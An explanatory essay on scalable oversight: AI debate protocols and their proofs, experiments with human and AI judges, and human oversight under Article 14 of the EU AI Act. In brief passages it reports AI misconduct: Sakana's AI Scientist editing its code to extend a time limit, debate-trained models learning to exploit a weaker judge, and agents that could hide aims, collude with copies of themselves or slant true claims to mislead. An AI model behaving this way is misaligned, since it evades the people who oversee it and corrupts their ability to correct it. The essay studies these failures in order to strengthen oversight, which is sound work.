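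### The rules

A simple debate has four steps:

1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, see the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. The judge reads the debate and decides which of them said the most that was true and useful.
4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

Alice and Bob may give the same answer, so the rules do not force either of them to lie. After training, a model can answer questions without debating them. To save human time, developers can also train another model to predict the judge's verdicts and let it judge most of the debates.

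The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a debater who lies gives the opponent an easy way to win, so training should push both sides towards honesty.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each gives only the reply that most damages the other's case, so the judge follows one path through a tree of possible arguments that would be far too large to read in full. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has conceded that Alaska was not the best answer.

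### What a limited judge can settle

A person checking a single answer is roughly like a computer checking a problem in NP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer is quick to check given suitable evidence. "Quick" means *polynomial time*, where the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A program could try one line of play at a time and reuse the same memory for the next, but trying every line would take too long in practice. PSPACE contains every problem in NP, and most researchers believe it contains many more.

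Irving and colleagues proved that with optimal play, debate lets a polynomial-time judge settle any question in PSPACE. Let q be the question, x Alice's statement, y Bob's reply and H the judge's procedure. Alice can win a debate of two statements if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = "yes"

Without Bob, this would be an NP problem, since Alice would only need to find an x that satisfies the judge. Bob's turn adds "for every y", and each further pair of turns adds another "there is" and another "for every". Any problem in PSPACE can be written in this form with a polynomial number of turns. In Go, the statements are the moves, and even a novice can check that they follow the rules and count the final score.

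Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, and it leaves out two difficulties. "Optimal play" assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The judge's procedure also defines the right answer, so the theorem does not allow for a judge who makes mistakes.

### A ledger with 1,024 entries

Suppose Alice claims that the 1,024 payments in a company's ledger add up to £512,500, when the true total is £512,000. Bob disputes this, and the judge has time to look up only one payment.

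Alice must give one total for the first 512 payments and another for the last 512. The judge checks that the two add up to £512,500. Her overall total is wrong by £500, so at least one half-total must also be wrong, whether she puts the whole error in one half or spreads it over both. Bob picks a half with a wrong total, and Alice must split it in the same way.

Each split halves the number of payments in dispute, from 1,024 to one after ten splits. By then Alice may be claiming that payment 387 was £640. The judge looks it up, finds £140 and declares Bob the winner. The judge has done ten additions and looked up one payment, instead of adding up the whole ledger. A ledger with a million payments would need 20 splits. Irving and colleagues use the same repeated halving to show how a judge could settle the number of primes in a huge range.

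If Alice's total is correct, she can give correct half-totals every time, and the last payment will match the ledger whatever Bob chooses. Honesty is therefore the winning strategy for both of them.

This works only if the judge can see the real entry at the end and Bob knows which half is wrong. Here he can find that out by adding up the payments himself. If a single payment were wrong and Bob had to guess at every split, his chance of reaching it would be 1/2^10, or one in 1,024, the same as if the judge looked up one payment at random.

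Two related proposals from 2018 also break a hard judgement into easier ones. In *iterated amplification*, a person answers a hard question by putting easier subquestions to copies of a model and combining their answers. Developers train the model to give the combined answer directly, then use the improved model on harder questions. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this as automating human judgement and then amplifying it. In *recursive reward modelling*, trained evaluators handle parts of the judgement and help to supervise other evaluators, starting from human judgement. Unlike debate, neither method depends on an opponent who gains by exposing a wrong sub-answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, says it is too early to tell whether debate or recursive reward modelling works better for agents in real use.

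### Flaws that nobody can find

For many questions, Bob can know that Alice is wrong without being able to point to her mistake. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after it arose spontaneously in debate experiments.

Suppose Alice claims that a number thousands of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two enormous primes. Bob quickly learns from a standard test that the number is not prime. But Alice divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the square root of the number, into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. To show which, Bob would have to find the factor, and no known method could do that in a reasonable time. Alice doesn't know where it is either. Bob has to guess, so he will probably dispute a true claim and lose.

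The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would find the factor. Real debaters would face the problem, and training would reward Alice for making such arguments.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) offers one way around this problem. Its honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computing, but has to write out the entire argument in a form that people could judge. For a large program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This loses much of the advantage of the ledger debate, in which Alice never had to explain the payments that Bob did not dispute.

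### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's job so that he no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
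4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a question that the judge can answer.

Alice's reward is proportional to the size of Bob's error, and is positive if she is right about the error's direction and negative if she is wrong. The judge sees only the last question, so in earlier rounds the protocol compares Bob's probability for a claim with the probabilities he then gives to its parts.

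In the prime-number example, Bob can say that each of the ten ranges has a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice picks a range, which most likely contains none, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she divides that range into ten again, his next estimates will typically be off by about 0.01. Alice gains almost nothing because she cannot point to a badly wrong estimate. Bob can still maintain that her original claim is false, so he now wins when neither side can find the flaw.

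Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce estimates that Alice cannot tell from the truth, using computing power comparable to hers. An honest Alice can also win, provided she knows the answer to every subclaim she uses and her argument is *stable*. Stability means that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most

ρ × ε

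where ρ is a limit set in advance. An argument with 100 steps that all have to be right needs a ρ of 100. A conclusion that follows from a two-thirds majority of studies needs a ρ of only about 4, however many studies there are.

If a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol will reject it. This is cautious, but it could rule out a lot of good work, since long technical arguments often depend on every step. The guarantee against lying also holds only on average over many questions, so Alice might still get away with a particular lie. The bound on Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so Alice can make only a few subclaims at a time.

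The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and corrected the error.

### Picking a subclaim at random

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in October 2026, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Without estimating anything, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks one of her subclaims at random and continues with that.

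Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a statistical method support it, and lists 66 that do. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support the method, so at least 17 of the 66 don't. Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one of these by picking a paper from the list at random. If Alice had listed only 50 papers, a single wrongly listed paper could have overturned her conclusion, and Bob would have had only a one in 50 chance of finding it. The protocol lets him reject such a narrow majority as too sensitive to a single error.

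Checking one paper may require further splits. If there are d levels of splitting, the chance of catching a false claim in one debate is at least

1 / ρ^d

With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is one in 64, so 190 debates would catch a lie about 95% of the time. By comparison, if every claim had 99 parts, checking everything would mean judging 99³, or about 970,000, final questions.

The same formula shows that random choice doesn't help with the ledger. Alice's total is right only if both half-totals are right, so ρ is 2, and with ten levels the chance of catching her is at least 1/2^10, which is no better than Bob's earlier guessing. Debate still suits the ledger because Bob can do the sums, whereas for the literature review random choice is enough.

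The October protocol works for the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee holds for each question separately. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more reliable. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can work with substantially fewer judgements if it treats the judge as a *black box* that answers questions without revealing how. Substantially reducing the number of judgements would require using some known structure in human judgement.

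### When neither model is truthful

Debate protects the judge only if one side argues for the right answer. If both debaters are copies of one model with the same hidden aim, they might both defend a falsehood, and the judge would hear no objection.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a judge can sometimes check a single untrusted model instead, though this takes considerably more work than a debate. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that reduces that work. Because people control the computer the model runs on, they can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the state and ask a different question. The restored model has no memory of the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to match the first.

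Suppose a model has worked out which laws a company has broken, in a computation that depends on thousands of small human judgements. The model first fixes a list of what it says those judgements would be. A program then checks in a few places that the result follows from the list, rewinding the model between questions. A person checks a few randomly chosen judgements. The computation must be *robust*, which means that changing up to a fraction ε of the judgements would not change the result. A false result therefore needs a list in which more than a fraction ε of the judgements are false, and the chance that k random checks miss all of them is less than

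(1 − ε)^k

Guan and colleagues tested this with an image classifier in place of the human judge. The computation took a majority vote of the classifier's opinions on up to 67 million partial views of a handwritten digit. Reversing a typical result would have required changing about 31% of the opinions, so about 76 checks were enough to reduce the chance of accepting a false result to less than one in a trillion.

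The experimenters point out that a person could have estimated this majority by sampling 76 views without the model's help. They also chose images on which the vote was not close. The experiment confirms that the method needs few judgements, but it does not show that useful questions are robust enough for the method. The guarantee also fails if the model can store notes somewhere that rewinding does not reset. Many agents can do this, including Anthropic's automated researchers, which shared a forum.

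### Misleading with true statements

A judge can reach the right verdict in a debate and still be misled about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) explains that a debater can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and how to order them. For example, a debater might correctly argue that one of two suppliers made the cheaper bid, but take all the price examples from years when that supplier had an accident. The judge would be right about the price but might also conclude that the supplier is dangerous, which nobody had debated and might be untrue.

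Holland and colleagues analyse a mathematical version of this. In each round a debater reports a probability, and the rules tolerate small errors because the judge can only estimate the true value. So the debater can make every report slightly too high or too low without losing. Each round carries very little information about the hidden topic, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

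The proposed remedy is to have the opponent look for errors that lean the same way over several rounds, which limits the tactic but does not eliminate it. The analysis measures what a transcript could convey and does not test whether people would be misled. It does show that a guarantee about the verdict does not extend to whatever else the judge comes to believe.

### Experiments with judges

Irving and colleagues ran the first debate experiment in 2018, with an image classifier as the judge. Two players saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to the judge. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the players chose the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time, even though in this calculation the liar could use whichever wrong digit worked best.

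*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mixed results of tests with human judges. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. In 2023, Michael and colleagues gave the debaters access to a text that the judges could not see, and debate worked better than *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. But real overseers often have all the evidence and lack the ability to evaluate it. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges that could see everything, and debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

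Carro and colleagues tested this harder situation with 507 people. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. One pair was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research. Participants chose a statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three short turns each, and chose again. About half had started with a false belief about the general topic.

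Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. This is encouraging, but 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from a coin toss. The debate group also started lower and had more room to improve. And the adviser defended each statement equally often, so half of the advice was wrong by design. A weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

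People also did better on related questions they had not seen debated, going from 50.6% to 58.4%. This difference was not statistically significant, though Carro and colleagues say that the benefit transfers. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

A weak judge may learn more from models that work together to resolve a disagreement than from models that debate as opponents. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two models look for the exact point on which they disagreed and allowed either to change its position. On expert-level questions, weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. But the method relies on both models sincerely looking for the truth, so an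 overseer who doubts their honesty still needs another method.

### Debate as a source of training reward

Debate was meant to produce better rewards for training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether it does. A strong model solved a problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, for which the researchers knew the right answers. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution.

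They compared this with two simpler arrangements. In one, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the model that wrote the solution also argued for it, with no critic. The table shows how much debate improved on this single adviser, using a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of the cases it got right.

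| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked: adviser → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better at spotting wrong solutions than the judge was from the solution alone, and when the judge tested the critic's objections. In the last two pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise what it had been told. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the size of the gain depends on the prompt. A simpler prompt reduced the 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair to 7.3 points.

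In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved was 7 to 10 percentage points lower. Approving a wrong solution is the more important error to avoid in training, because it teaches the model to produce more like it. A second independent adviser did not have the same benefit in the two code pairs where the researchers tried it.

Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later exchanges left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairs. A single critique takes much less computation than a debate, so it is probably the better choice for tasks like these. The later turns might matter more when a dispute has to go through many splits, as with the ledger, but this experiment did not test that.

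Elasky and colleagues did not train any models on the resulting rewards, but other researchers have. Carro and colleagues describe two such studies from 2026. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Wells and colleagues trained models on math problems with a weaker AI judge, and the models became more accurate but also learned to exploit the judge.

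### Which questions suit debate

Debate is most promising when a dispute can end in a fact the judge can look up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a large change to a program. The critic says one function returns a wrong value, the change's author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one call to a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the installed version is different. The judge can settle this by checking the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

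The judge must also understand how the parts support the whole. Either the opponent must be able to find a wrong part, as in the ledger, or the conclusion must still hold when a few parts are wrong, as in the literature review. Debate therefore works poorly for a long argument in which every step is essential and errors are hard to find. A formal mathematical proof avoids this difficulty because a proof checker examines every step.

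Many important questions never reduce to a fact that someone can look up. A debate about whether an experiment is worth running may narrow to how much one confounding factor matters, and experts may disagree about that too. The theorems do not help here, because in them the judge's answer to the last question is correct by definition.

Even occasional mistakes by the judge can make an honest debater hard to tell from a lying one. Suppose the judge of the literature review gives the wrong answer to 2% of final questions, at random. An honest Alice would have only about a 2% chance of winning all 190 debates (0.98^190 ≈ 0.02). The judge could allow her a few losses, but an honest Alice would lose 2% of the debates on average and a lying Alice might lose only 3.5%, so it would take more than a thousand debates to tell the two apart reliably.

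Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study this trade-off more generally. Each additional check makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but also gives a true claim another chance to be rejected. Several small checks can still be better than one large one if each is easy enough to do reliably. They cite an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which such reliability was hard to achieve. Judges who each saw a single step of an argument caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

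The judge's mistakes are also unlikely to be random, because the debaters choose which question comes last. In the 2018 experiment, the classifier's mistakes on random pixels were fairly spread out, but successful lies mostly involved the digits 8 and 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8, which was easy. This pattern may be specific to that game, which let players reveal only the bright pixels. But training rewards debaters for finding such weaknesses in any judge, including a person's tendency to favour what they already believe. Repeating the debate will not correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

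### The five questions for debate

1. **Who writes the target?** Whoever chooses the question and tells the judge what counts as winning. Alice also has considerable influence, because she decides how to split the claim.
2. **What measures the output?** The opponent looks for a weak point, and the judge checks the one that the debate ends on. Nobody has to read the rest of the work.
3. **What decides acceptance?** The judge's verdict. In large-scale training this would usually be a model's prediction of that verdict, so people would need to compare the two regularly.
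4. **What can be undone?** People can reopen a single verdict and hold the debate again with another judge. If training has taught a model to exploit a judge's weakness, they may have to return to an earlier version of the model.
5. **What is left for people to judge?** The last question in each debate, whether the parts of a claim really support the whole, and whether the debate has left them believing something that nobody argued for.

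## Human reviewers and the EU's duty of human oversight

Debate leaves the last question to a judge, and European law also relies on people's judgement for many uses of AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to make human oversight possible for every system the Act classes as high-risk, from software that ranks job applicants to AI in medical devices. Oversight only protects people if the person in charge can tell when the system is wrong. Several experiments have tested whether people can, and most of the results are discouraging.

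### What Article 14 requires

The Act mostly classifies systems by their use. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, while Annex I covers products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. An agent that proves theorems or writes ordinary software is not high-risk just because nobody can check its work, so Article 14 does not apply to most of the AI work described so far.

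Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a company that provides a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The company can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
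- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

These measures have to be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy. The Article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

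The EU's AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But this rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and a false match in those fields can lead to someone being detained.

The duty was originally due to apply to Annex III uses from August 2026. Under the 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, it applies to those uses from December 2, 2027, and to Annex I products from August 2, 2028, according to *Article 14* on the AI Act Documents website.

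### Fact-checking with AI help

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared people, AI and combinations of the two at checking facts. The study used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, and careful raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common judgement, and its confidence was the share of valid judgements that matched it.

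The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote of the raters. The researchers recruited the raters online without testing their fact-checking skills. If five people are each right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority should be right about 90% of the time. The real vote averaged 5.5 ratings per sentence and did much worse, so the raters must often have been wrong about the same sentences. For the same reason, a second reviewer under the EU's biometric rule may add less protection than expected.

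People did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower. Their majority was right about 71.3% of these, and the AI about 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest improved overall accuracy by

(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points

to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same data, so the gain on new sentences might be smaller.

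They then gave different groups of raters nine kinds of AI help with the hard sentences. Only showing raters the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, significantly improved overall accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

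Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also led people to trust wrong verdicts. Showing people the case for each side, as in a short debate, avoided this misplaced trust but did not help them when the AI was right.

The raters had seen several warnings that the AI could be wrong or misleading, so being aware of automation bias, as Article 14 requires, was not enough to prevent it. Leaving the verdict off the screen did work. The Article also requires suitable interface tools, so regulators could ask companies to show that their interface doesn't make reviewers worse at catching errors.

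In a larger group that included people from earlier rounds, evidence and routing together reached 91.3%. But by the final round, individual accuracy without help had risen to 82.7%, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the full output with verdicts and confidence made people less accurate. Routing to these more practised raters without AI help reached 90.3%, so much of the apparent benefit of evidence may have come from practice.

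*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found the same over-reliance in tasks closer to AI safety. It collected judgements on 3,957 items, including whether a model was lying and whether an agent's plan was dangerous. Three raters judged each item, and the study used their most common answer. One kind of help showed raters three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, with reasons, in random order. The other used Gemini to split the task into parts and fill in the parts where its confidence was high.

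| Help | Accuracy on all items | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | +7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Task split into parts | 62.5% → 64.5% | +11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. When an agent's plan was unsafe, unaided raters recognised this 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for those with help. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish cause and effect. They did not test evidence alone, the only kind of help that had worked for Jain and colleagues.

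### Research that makes people more confident in a wrong answer

An earlier experiment had been more encouraging. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a chatbot answered difficult multiple-choice questions better than people or the chatbot did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025), presented at the AAAI conference in January 2026. On factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

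Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they already knew the answers to and accepted the chatbot's answers to the others. This strategy helps as long as people know things the model doesn't, so it will help less as models improve. The message counts are weak evidence for this explanation, since harder questions would probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern also did not appear in reading comprehension questions.

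For their first new experiment, they chose subjects that most people know little about: medicine, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. The 192 participants each answered four questions, three of which the model had originally answered correctly. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its original answer. Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, although they did better on the questions that the model had got wrong.

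The second experiment gave people much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, which took roughly 1,700 hours in total. Half of them also had an AI-written list of things to check. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Accepting every answer would again have scored 75%. The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a second wave, in which people earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

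Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, but the best two scored 90% and 88%, both higher than anyone's score among the 106 people in the main experiment. A group of ten is too small to show that seeing AI answers lowers good researchers' scores.

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. It can mislead a conscientious checker because wrong answers usually contain many true statements. Suppose an AI system is right 75% of the time. A particular supporting claim turns out to be true in 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. After confirming that claim, a reviewer's confidence should be

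(0.75 × 0.95) / (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.85) ≈ 77%

which is only two points higher than before. Someone who takes each confirmed claim as strong support will soon be far too confident. It would be more useful to check a claim that is usually false when the answer is wrong, but the reviewer has to know the subject well enough to choose one.

GPT-4 dates from 2023. If a newer model answered 95% of such questions correctly, people would find it even harder to do better than they would by accepting every answer, and the remaining errors might be harder to spot.

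### Approval fatigue and the loss of skill

People in these experiments only had to judge answers. Someone overseeing an agent at work also has their own job to do, and the agent may interrupt them many times a day to ask for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the resulting *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

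Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 500 is harmful. The overseer will see about one harmful request a week, and someone who approves everything will be right 99.8% of the time. If the agent becomes ten times safer, harmful requests will arrive about once every ten weeks and the overseer will have even less reason to expect one. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, also argues that when agents are usually right, people become complacent and find it harder to notice when something does go wrong.

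Passi and Singh argue that a pause button is useful only to someone who knows what the agent has done and when to press it. They give the example of the AI Scientist, a research agent that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who read only the finished results could easily have missed this.

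Lisanne Bainbridge raised the worry about skill in 1983, long before AI agents. She argued that as a system takes over more of the work, its operators lose both their skill at that work and their awareness of what is going on. To her, the irony was that operators still have to step in when the system fails, often in a rare and difficult situation that they are now poorly prepared to handle.

Mitchell and colleagues think this is already happening with AI agents, and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent to follow its stated plan, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite a study of essay writing, rather than oversight, that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used AI. Their paper, which argues from other people's research, makes a good case that the danger exists but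 does not measure how quickly overseers lose their skills.

The fact-checking experiments suggest that the slogan is too general. Raters' unaided accuracy rose by 7.6 points between the first and final rounds, although better raters may also have been more likely to return. These raters were actively checking facts, whereas Bainbridge's argument is about people who mostly watch a machine do the work. Reviewers may therefore keep their skills if they regularly do some of the work themselves.

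Tired reviewers could also make training on human approval more dangerous, because their judgment would get worse over time. They would reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and the next model would produce more of these. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and have not observed it in a particular product.

### Testing the overseers

Among many remedies, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organisations plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the overseer catches. This provides the measurement that Article 14 lacks. If a reviewer misses 12 of 20 planted errors, the organisation knows it has a problem before a real error causes harm. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and software must block any harmful planted request that the reviewer approves. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that organisations might misuse the results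 to monitor their staff.

Another remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This should help people who know the subject but is unlikely to be enough for those who don't. In both experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people answered first, but most knew too little to do much better than guessing, and they still deferred to the model.

Organisations can also schedule breaks, move people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing a reviewer who does not benefit from approving the output. Passi and Singh add that employers should assign oversight only to people with enough time, training, authority and expertise. Otherwise those people become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had no real chance to prevent.

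All this costs money, and Mitchell and colleagues note that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. A company that adopted AI to save labour has a reason to do as little of this as the law allows.

### Sending uncertain items to people

Because people's attention is limited, the fact-checking system sent them only the items on which the AI was unsure. This works only if the AI's confidence is lower when it is wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly *calibrated*, because its confidence matches its accuracy, but that confidence doesn't help people choose which answers to check.

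Even in the successful experiment, people never saw most of the AI's errors. The AI got about 236 sentences wrong, but only about 111 of these were among the 280 that people reviewed. It was confident about the other 125. Sending people a random sample of the confident answers would show how common such errors are, though it would not catch many of them.

Routing has worked less well on other tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, built a set of 1,886 questions that ranged from science to detecting deception, and tested routing on 1,586 of them. Routing raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, because the AI's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong. Even perfect routing could have added little more than 8.9 percentage points, because people were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

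Routing could have helped more in the study by Shi and colleagues, where unaided people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items. Always choosing whichever was right would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, routing did 0.3 points worse on average than using the better of the two alone. It did worse even though the researchers picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results.

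The confidence scores were too weak a guide to which answers were wrong. If you picked one of Sonnet's right answers and one of its wrong answers at random, its stated confidence would be higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Rescaling the scores made the percentages more accurate but not much more useful for identifying errors.

Replacing the human reviewers with a second model would probably not solve this, because Sonnet's and Gemini's mistakes overlapped more with each other than with people's. People could still contribute, but it was hard to know when to ask them.

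### When an agent should ask

Routing is harder for an agent that acts, because a person may have no chance to correct the action afterwards. In the model in *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent proposes an action and either goes ahead ("play") or asks for permission ("ask"). The person chooses whether to trust or oversee the agent without knowing which option the agent will choose. The person can replace the action only if the agent asks and the person has chosen to oversee. Safety therefore depends on *corrigibility*, the agent's willingness to accept correction.

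A simple rule for the agent would be to ask whenever

p × r × (cost of the mistake) > cost of asking

where p is the chance that the action is a mistake and r is the chance that the reviewer would catch it. Suppose wrongly deleting a file would cost £10,000, an interruption costs £5 and the reviewer catches every mistake. The agent should then ask whenever p is above one in 2,000. If the reviewer catches only half of all mistakes, it should ask only when p is above one in 1,000. A high rate of questions can itself reduce r through approval fatigue, so the right threshold depends partly on how often the agent has already asked.

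The rule assumes that the agent estimates p well and acts on it honestly. If the real risk is 1 in 100 but the agent thinks it is 1 in 10,000, it will delete the file without asking, at an average cost of £100 per deletion. An agent with a hidden aim could also choose not to ask.

Overconfidence may be hard to correct in this arrangement. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) extends the model to cases where each side knows something the other doesn't, such as what the person wants. The agent sees whether the person chose to trust or oversee it only when it asks, so an agent that rarely asks has few chances to learn what people object to.

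Article 14 would not allow a high-risk system to rely on such a rule alone, because overseers must be able to intervene whether or not the system asks. This protects people from an agent that fails to ask when it should, provided the overseers notice in time.

### Calibrated thresholds for holding back

A third approach is to test how far a confidence score can be trusted before relying on it. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) has a model sample several lines of reasoning, and withholds the answer when too few of them agree. To set the threshold, it uses a statistical method called *conformal risk control*. People collect n cases with known answers and raise the threshold until

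(confident errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where a confident error is a wrong answer that the system did not withhold, and α is the error rate people will accept. With 999 test cases and an α of 2%, the threshold must leave no more than 19 confident errors.

This doesn't require the confidence score to be accurate. If the score is poor, the system must withhold more answers to stay within the limit. But the 2% is a share of all cases, including those the system declines to answer. If it answers only 100 of 1,000 cases, up to 20 of those could be wrong on average, or one in five. An overseer who sees only the answers may think they are much safer than they are.

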